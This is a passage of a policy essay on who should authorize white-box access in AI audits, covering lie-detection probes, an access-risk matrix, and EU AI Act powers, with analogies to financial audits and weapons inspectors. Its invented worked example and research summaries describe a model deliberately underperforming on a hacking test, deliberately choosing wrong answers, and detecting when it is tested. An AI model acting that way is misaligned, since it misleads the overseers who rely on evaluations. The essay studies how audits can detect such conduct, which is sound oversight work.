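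More data could replace internals on some models but not others. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer worked better than 100 transcripts with one. On Gemma the two did equally well, and on Qwen the larger set without a layer did much worse. Whoever decides on access to a closed model won't know in advance which of these three the model resembles.

The researchers had trained these high-scoring probes on models instructed to lie. When they tested the same probes on other kinds of lie, with all the data and layers available, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these tests, a model deliberately chose the wrong option on a hazardous question from a user who had announced harmful intent. There the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned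 details peculiar to the first kind of lie. An auditor that wants activations in order to run a probe should show that the probe works on the kind of concealment the auditor suspects, because otherwise the developer would bear a risk for a result that means little.

The study alone cannot settle whether deeper access is necessary. Its scores are lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same access, and a probe's failure on outputs does not prove that outputs are useless. The study also left out access to weights and training data, and further training of the model. An auditor can still use its method. Before requesting access to internals, the auditor could rehearse the analysis on an open model with a similar problem planted in it, first with outputs alone and then with one layer, and attach both scores to the request.

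### Proportionality: what the access puts at risk

Access can be necessary and still too dangerous to grant in the form requested, so whoever decides needs to know what each kind of access exposes. Hurel and colleagues drew up an Access–Risk Matrix for this purpose after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. They rate a risk high if the access is a primary means of attack, medium if it makes an attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

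| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access continuing after it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |

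Even ordinary queries carry a high risk of one kind, so refusing white-box access does not make an audit safe. The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden fault that stays in the model and affects everyone who uses it.

The matrix is too coarse to decide a case by itself. It puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, although the high rating for theft mainly reflects the risk that someone will take the weights. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. But an auditor who reads a few activations on the developer's own servers has no weights to leak. Whoever decides should therefore rate the specific operation requested and use the row only as a starting point.

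Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and left access by regulators out of the project's scope. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only the risks of access. Whoever decides on the request has to weigh these risks against the harm the model could do if the developer's claim is false, which is why the request begins with the claim.

Security measures can change the balance by reducing the risk of access. Besides logs and expiring accounts, the same report recommends screening staff and using environments from which nobody can export data. It makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the contractual ones. A developer should therefore not be able to defeat a request by pointing out that it has no secure environment. A better response is to order the access and set a date by which the developer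 must have the environment ready.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an auditor suspects on day 8 of a 20-day audit that a model is failing a hacking test on purpose. The middle column shows the auditor's request, and the right-hand column shows what an arbiter might grant.

| Field | Request | Narrower grant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under audit | The model's score of 31 percent on the developer's hacking test reflects its full ability | Accepted |
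| Finding | 31 of 100 exercises solved, but 58 of 100 on a harder set that needs the same skills. In 22 of the 69 failures the model worked out the right method, then entered a wrong final command | Reasonable suspicion |
| Access sought | Activations at every layer for the release candidate and four earlier checkpoints; further training on the auditor's solutions; all hacking-related training records; 10 working days | Release candidate only. Compressed activations from two layers for 600 transcripts; further training on a disposable copy; 6 working days. No training records yet |
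| Why lesser access will not do | Six rewordings left the score unchanged. Reasoning traces and output probabilities do not show whether the wrong commands are mistakes | Accepted for the release candidate, but not for the other items |
| Security measures | Two named analysts, developer's servers, full log | The same, plus credentials that expire after day 15 and deletion of the auditor's data after its report |
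| Deadline and reason | Access from day 10, because the developer decides on release on day 21 | Access from day 10 |

The arbiter allows one layer near the output, where Goyal and colleagues found most of the benefit, and a second about 60 percent of the way through the network, because that depth still helped on Mistral. The auditor doesn't need the raw activations. To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from several thousand numbers to 256, and the probes still did well. Nobody has shown how well this protects a developer's secrets, but the developer hands over less data.

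Computing time is a poor reason for delay here. The researchers extracted activations for about 20,800 transcripts in 2.4 hours of GPU time. A frontier model would need more GPU time per transcript, but the grant covers only 600 transcripts.

Further training is less risky than it looks on RUSI's matrix if it is done on a copy that no customer will ever use. It changes the model's internals, but a fault planted in that copy would harm nobody, and the developer can run the training itself and delete the copy afterwards. Further training may also be the more useful half of the grant, since it restored the full performance of both underperforming models in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. It sometimes raised the scores of models that were not underperforming too, so the arbiter should ask the auditor to try it on an ordinary model for comparison. The arbiter should also require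 the auditor to test its probe on a kind of deliberate failure that the probe was not trained on, and to publish that score with the result.

If the copy's score jumps from 31 to 60 percent, the auditor will have a stronger finding and five days left to file a second request, which might well be for the training records. The arbiter withheld them because the auditor hadn't said what it would look for in them, and because they carry a high risk of accidental exposure and of helping a rival rebuild the model. Withholding them is the part of the arbiter's decision most likely to prove a mistake. In the 2025 auditing game, the teams that found the hidden objective relied heavily on training data, so the auditor would have a good argument for a narrow search of the records, run by the developer on terms the auditor chooses.

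## The auditor decides alone

In the worked example, an auditor with the power to decide alone would not have needed the arbiter's consent. It would have told the developer that the audit required the training records, and the developer would have had to give it access to them.

None of the assessors in OpenAI's four agreements can decide alone to get deeper access. Company auditors in Britain can, and so can some international weapons inspectors. The history of their powers is well documented, but any lesson for AI audits is an inference.

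### Standing access and access on notice

An auditor with standing access may open everything relevant from the first day, so it never has to escalate. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for this kind of access, equal to that of highly privileged employees. Anthropic moved in this direction with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But Anthropic chose to give this access, and if the decision were really the auditor's, Anthropic could not take it back.

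With access on notice, the auditor starts with black-box or grey-box access and can demand further access by written notice. The developer then has a fixed time to comply. The auditor opens only what a finding calls for, so fewer secrets are at risk. Each notice also leaves a dated record of what the auditor wanted and why, whereas a log of standing access shows only which files the auditor opened.

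If the auditor gives notice, the developer learns where the auditor is looking and, with a day's warning, could delete logs or prepare a different checkpoint. A rule that relies on notice should therefore require the developer to preserve all records from the start of the audit and to register a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint.

### Company auditors in Britain

Under section 499 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor has a right of access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require information and explanations from the company's directors and employees, from anyone who holds its books, and from its British subsidiaries. The auditor judges what is necessary and needs no grounds for suspicion or court permission, though it can seek an injunction if the company resists. The main exception is legally privileged material. Anyone who knowingly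 or recklessly misleads the auditor on a material point can go to prison for up to two years, and anyone who fails to answer without delay risks a fine.

A financial auditor can also use its opinion as leverage. If it cannot get the information it needs, it must say so in its report. If the gap could seriously affect the accounts as a whole, it must decline to give an opinion on them or withdraw from the audit. Companies fear this because lenders and investors expect a clean opinion. AI evaluators can already make a similar statement, as Apollo plans to do, but a developer loses little until customers, insurers or regulators treat a missing conclusion as a reason to avoid the developer.

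An auditor with a right of access might not use it. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. KPMG had full statutory rights of access, yet the regulator found that its auditors had not gathered enough evidence or properly challenged what Carillion's managers told them. In 2022 the regulator had fined KPMG £14.4 million because staff misled its inspectors about audits of Carillion and another company. Reviewers of AI auditors would therefore do better to rely on automatic access logs than on the auditors' own notes.

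### Nuclear inspectors and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt to give inspectors wider access. Under the protocol, the agency can demand "complementary access" to places outside its routine inspections, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the agency can cut the notice to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.

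Member states do not vote on these visits, whereas a dispute over one of the agency's rarely used special inspections can go to its board. But the agency must follow several rules:

- It gives notice in writing, with its reasons and a list of planned activities.
- It may not check states' declarations "mechanistically or systematically".
- If it wants to resolve an inconsistency, it first lets the state explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.
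- State officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not hold them up.
- The state can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets and other sensitive information but must still let inspectors do what they need to reach a credible conclusion.

Inspectors do need the board's approval for one method, taking environmental samples across a wide area. The drafters were willing to let inspectors choose a building to visit, but not decide alone on something so broad.

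A rule for AI audits could copy these notice periods. The developer might have 24 hours to provide access to activations for the first time, and two hours to add another layer or more transcripts through an interface that is already running. The equivalent of managed access is for the auditor to run analyses on the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the weights.

A short notice period helps only if the other side complies. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran where it suspected past undeclared nuclear work, using a procedure designed to take 24 hours. Iran refused. In June, the IAEA's board called on Iran to cooperate, and inspectors reached one site in late August and the other in September.

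### UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had broader powers. The UN Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to declare its sites, and UNSCOM could inspect those and any others it chose. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, and the Council demanded that Iraq give them immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access.

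UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. But it could not uncover everything by choosing which sites to inspect. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, in 1991, when Iraq was calling it a civilian factory. Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995, after UNSCOM had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than the country's hospitals could use.

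Iraq also narrowed the inspectors' access by claiming that some sites needed special treatment. It turned a team away from several sites on 11 and 12 June 1996, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the refusal. Later that month, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, agreed to a procedure for sites that Iraq called sensitive, under which only a few inspectors would enter at first, accompanied by a senior Iraqi official. In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed to further restrictions at eight presidential sites, where senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors. By the time the inspectors arrived that spring, Iraq had largely emptied the buildings. A developer could ask for similar treatment of its internal-only models. If the auditor agreed, it would lose the advantage of surprise, and possibly evidence, in the cases where it most needed them.

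No state could veto an individual inspection, but UNSCOM depended on the Security Council to enforce its decisions, and the Council's support weakened. In October 1997 the Council threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling if Iraq kept obstructing inspections, but five of its fifteen members abstained, including China, France and Russia. Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998. UNSCOM's inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

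Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. But many of its experts were on loan from governments, which made the charge easy to believe. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a body that employed its own staff.

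A developer could make the same accusation if an auditor had ties to a rival. An auditor that chooses what to open can learn a company's methods while pursuing a legitimate question, and nobody would have checked beforehand whether the question required that access.

### What happens when the audited company picks the auditor

Companies can also influence auditors through money. The best evidence is a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

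In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. In back-checks, technical staff repeated a random sample of the pollution measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

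Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney emissions. In Gujarat, a technician could return with an instrument and measure the same pollutant, but a second team would need the same access as the first to repeat a white-box analysis, which would expose the developer twice.

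The experiment measured false reports, not how auditors use access. If dependence has a similar effect on AI audits, a captured auditor with the power to escalate would not use it, and outsiders could not distinguish its audit from an audit of a sound model. A back-check should therefore include audits in which the auditor never sought white-box access.

### How AI evaluators depend on developers

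Gujarat's auditors softened their findings, and many AI evaluators have similar reasons to, though whether they do is unknown. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many evaluators are small organizations, which makes it harder for them to do without a developer's money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules.

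Paying auditors centrally would remove one source of pressure, but they could still worry about losing future invitations, a concern that the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face breach described. METR is funded by donations, but it also gets free use of developers' models for its own research and engineering, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. Assigning auditors at random would better address the worry about invitations, because a developer could not reward a friendly auditor by choosing it again.

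Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, however. If only three organizations can do white-box work on frontier models, each will conduct a third of a developer's audits on average, which gives the developer plenty of opportunity to win their favor. Random assignment also doesn't stop evaluators from hoping to work for the company they are assessing.

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies less directly, through their donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the ties of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assess those companies.

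Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether outsiders have reason to trust the arrangement. He does not show that these ties changed any finding, and he says his map is not exhaustive. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of a conflict. That test matters more when the auditor decides alone, because no arbiter has to approve its access to the developer's secrets.

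### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's post by pointing him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard requires evaluators to be free of organizational or financial control by the company whose system they evaluate, and to clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters.

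*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, identifies several gaps in the checklist. The most serious is in the question about employment, which asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

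Bak-Coleman found a case of this in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from disclosures that METR published with the assessment, but readers who relied on the checklist alone would have missed them.

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that an evaluator may have ties to a competitor of the company it evaluates. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. If a rival owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose them but may continue the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has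 any control. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member tied to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. AI auditing could adopt a similar rule, letting a specialist with such a tie help interpret results while others decide what white-box access to authorize.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the checklist has no specific question that would reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage.

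AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts probably covers job talks and some family ties, even where the checklist has no question about them. In its letter, the Forum presents AEF-1 as one example of such conditions and acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary". A longer look-back period would be easy to add, but the field is so small that a strict ban on recent employees might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Future access is a harder problem, because disclosure does not remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which evaluators cannot do by tightening their own standard.

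### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader proposal that covers both access and independence. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they need more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

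Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance sought. This could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Much of the argument about access would then take place before the audit, when somebody chooses the level of assurance. A developer that wanted to keep auditors away from its model's internals could press for a lower level instead of refusing a request later. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. If a developer had to honour those adjustments, the auditor would in effect decide alone whether to escalate.

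The proposal combines this freedom with stricter independence rules. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People who moved between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. That would do much to close the gap Bak-Coleman found, because a job offer is worth less to an evaluator who must wait to accept it. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

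Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might gain access under it but would also have to answer to the nonprofit.

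In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Auditors could be chosen at random from such a registry, and the threat of removal from it would give them a reason not to misuse their access.

### Fast and hard to block, but weakly accountable

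No other authorizing body can decide faster than the auditor. Standing access requires no decision, and 24 hours' notice takes a fifth of a five-day audit or a twentieth of a twenty-day one. The longest delay depends on how quickly the developer provides access. Iran's refusal showed that a deadline needs a penalty for missing it. The developer should also have a working white-box interface before the audit begins.

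The request is also hard to block politically, because no council or official has to agree to it. But if a developer refuses a notice and only a minister can impose a penalty, the minister can block access by doing nothing. British company auditors are better protected because they can go to court themselves.

An auditor's resistance to capture depends almost entirely on who chooses and pays it. A developer has to win over only the auditor, which today it usually selects itself. The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment, central payment and back-checks could make auditors much harder to capture. Without these measures, giving auditors more power might change little, because those most dependent on developers would be the least likely to use it.

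This arrangement is weakest on accountability. An auditor bears little of the burden of a needless inspection, so it may escalate to white-box access on the slightest suspicion. If it hopes for a job with the developer, it may choose not to escalate even when it has strong grounds. Nobody corrects either bias unless the auditor has to justify its choices to someone else.

Publishing the results is not enough for this, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. METR worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR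 had found most informative. METR could say so, and could say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate, but acknowledged that the redactions made it harder to "check METR's work", KSL reported.

A reviewer would need to see the unredacted evidence, the auditor's notices and the developer's access logs. It could then disqualify an auditor that had used white-box access without good reason or ignored an obvious lead. Because review cannot undo a leak, the case for letting the auditor decide alone is much stronger when the auditor works through a monitored interface than when it can take material away.

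## The regulator authorizes its own access: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that handles many kinds of task, such as the model behind a chatbot), demand that the developer open it, and fine a developer that refuses. It acts through its AI Office. An auditor that decides alone, by contrast, depends on somebody else to punish a developer that ignores its notice. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage informally with developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has been able to compel them.

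### From an alert to a fine

The table follows the Act's official text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. It also includes details from two sets of Commission rules and the hearing rights discussed below. The Board is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which each member state has a representative.

| Step | Who can start it | Who must hear of it first | What the document must state | When the developer can object |
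|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the Act's scientific panel | Nobody, but the Commission must inform the Board before acting on it | The developer's contact point, the facts and the reasons for the alert | No set procedure, since an alert doesn't oblige the developer to do anything |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the panel's request | Nobody, unless it follows an alert | Legal basis, purpose, information required, deadline, possible fines | Beforehand if the AI Office offers a dialogue; afterwards in court if the request is a binding decision |
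| Evaluation and access (Article 92) | The AI Office starts the evaluation; the Commission requests access | The Board, before the evaluation | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines, technical means and conditions | Arguably at a hearing beforehand, unless the matter is urgent; afterwards in court |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | Nobody, unless they follow an alert | The exact grounds | At a hearing beforehand, unless the matter is urgent; afterwards in court |
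| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | The developer, which receives preliminary findings | The findings against the developer | In writing beforehand, with at least 21 days to reply; afterwards in court |

The Commission does not always have to take these steps in order. To check whether a developer complies with the Act, the AI Office may evaluate the model only if the information it requested is insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause), it can evaluate the model without requesting information first, whether or not it has received an alert.

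The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but doesn't need its consent. The Act does not clearly require a new consultation each time the Commission wants deeper access. If none is required, the Commission could move from a model's outputs to its internals without consulting the member states again.

### The scientific panel's vote

In June, ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointment of the scientific panel, which consists of 60 independent experts with two-year terms. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk. That wording resembles the reasonable-suspicion standard, but EU courts have not yet interpreted it.

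The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, whether or not they all vote. With every seat filled, that is 31 votes, so 30 members can stop an alert by staying away. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline. This would help prevent absences from blocking an alert, but a single objection could still force a vote.

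The panel needs fewer votes to request information than to issue an alert. If a third of the panel agrees (20 of its 60 members), the expert in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer. The expert must show that the task would fail without the information and that the request covers only what the task needs.

The AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert or a request for information. If it asks the panel for more detail, the two weeks start when the answer arrives. The office must give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert without acting, even though an alert is more serious.

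The panel is better protected from developers than from the Commission. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. But the Commission appoints them, can renew their terms, and helps run their secretariat. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who investigate a suspicion on their own initiative are not paid for that work. The AI Office can still open an evaluation without an alert from the panel, so a deadlocked panel cannot prevent one.

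### Whether Article 92 reaches weights and activations

Under Article 92, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface that lets software query the model. The article does not mention weights or activations.

A developer could argue that this omission was deliberate. Weights are produced by training, not written by engineers as source code is. In Annex VII, lawmakers gave assessors of certain high-risk systems access to a trained model's parameters, but only after other ways of checking it have failed. They could have written the same into Article 92. Weights are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a court might expect lawmakers to name them if a regulator is to be allowed to demand them.

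On the other hand, "including" introduces an example, and "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover an interface for reading activations. The article's purpose also favours a broad reading, since queries alone may not expose a systemic risk in a model that can detect when it is being tested.

The Commission took the broad view in its rules on evaluations and fines, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules, access may include:

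- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"
- every level of access that the developer's employees have, and possibly more

Activations fit the third description well, although the word does not appear in the rules. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially hinder the evaluation. The rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Developers had advance notice, since CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) had pointed out how broad the access powers were in March, while the draft was open for comment.

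These rules don't fully settle the matter, because an implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but not extend it. The broad reading is probably better, but the narrow one is plausible enough that a developer could still ask the EU courts to rule that the Commission exceeded its powers.

Training records are harder to obtain under Article 92, which concerns access to "the model", and the Commission's list does not mention training data. Employee-level access might cover it. If it doesn't, the Commission can request the records as information under Article 91, but on its own initiative it can do so only to assess compliance with the Act. Because training data mattered so much in the 2025 auditing game, the Commission would be wise to send requests under both articles together.

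The Commission's access power may not cover some unreleased models at all, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission would therefore probably have had no power under Article 92 to inspect the internals of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that tracks its access to the model, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This keeps the developer from learning what the evaluators are looking for, but it also removes the record a reviewer would use to check whether the evaluators stayed within their terms. The Commission could keep its own tamper-proof log and open it to a judge if the developer complains, though the rules don't require this.

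### Objecting before and after access

*Article 94* of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives AI developers the procedural rights that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) already gave companies selling regulated products. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order and tell the company what remedies it has. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its action.

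It is less clear whether a developer gets this hearing before an access decision. The wording seems to favour a hearing, because the right covers "any" decision and the Commission's own rules call a request for model access a decision. But the Commission may well disagree. A demand for access only gathers evidence, and the Act mentions an optional dialogue at this stage. The Commission's 2026 rules also provide a right to reply before a fine but no hearing before access.

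If each escalation requires a new hearing, at ten working days each, two escalations would use up a 20-day audit. The Commission could avoid this by writing a first decision that covers several levels of access and states what finding would trigger each one. The developer could then object to the whole plan at once. Under such a decision, the auditor in the earlier worked example could have searched the training records after the copy's score jumped, without a new hearing.

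The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. But filing a case does not normally suspend the decision. Unless a judge orders a suspension, the developer must either give access to the model while the case is pending or risk a fine.

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

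However, a fine may not secure access to the model, because a rich developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay. EU competition law also has periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. The Commission's stronger threat is to restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if a first examination suggests a breach of the Act.

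The AI Office has weaker powers over a developer's staff. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and conduct interviews when it investigates certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model. Article 92 gives it no equivalent powers for the model itself. The office might therefore find it easier to question employees about a chatbot than about the underlying model.

### Mythos and the first information requests

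Before August, the Commission had no more power over access than a private auditor. By May 2026, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, without obtaining access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, and OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided a question about whether it had requested access to Mythos. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the Commission and Anthropic had not yet discussed access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused a request.

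On 10 September, less than six weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had since gained some form of access. The timing suggests that the powers may have strengthened the Commission's position, but it isn't evidence that the Commission used them.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. 24 August is more likely, since Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

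One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler says the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 101 the Commission can still fine a developer that fails to answer a request under Article 91.

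The Commission does not appear to have begun an evaluation under Article 92. Mondaq describes one as a possible next step if the answers prove insufficient, and the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" even now that it has formal powers. These dialogues are a reasonable way to get information from a cooperative company, but the Act sets no limit on their length, so a developer that wants to avoid white-box access can prolong one for months.

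The AI Office has few staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expects its first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

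### Widening an embedded evaluation

Under its agreements with outside assessors, OpenAI decides whether an assessor may see more. The AI Office is now looking for other ways to settle that question. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the office invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. It asks how the scope of an evaluation could expand partway through, how to resolve the resulting disputes, and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access a developer refused.

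An evaluator's rights depend on who appointed it. An evaluator appointed by the developer has only the rights in its contract. If the Commission appoints the same person as an independent expert under Article 92, a developer that turns the expert away is refusing the Commission and risks a fine. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

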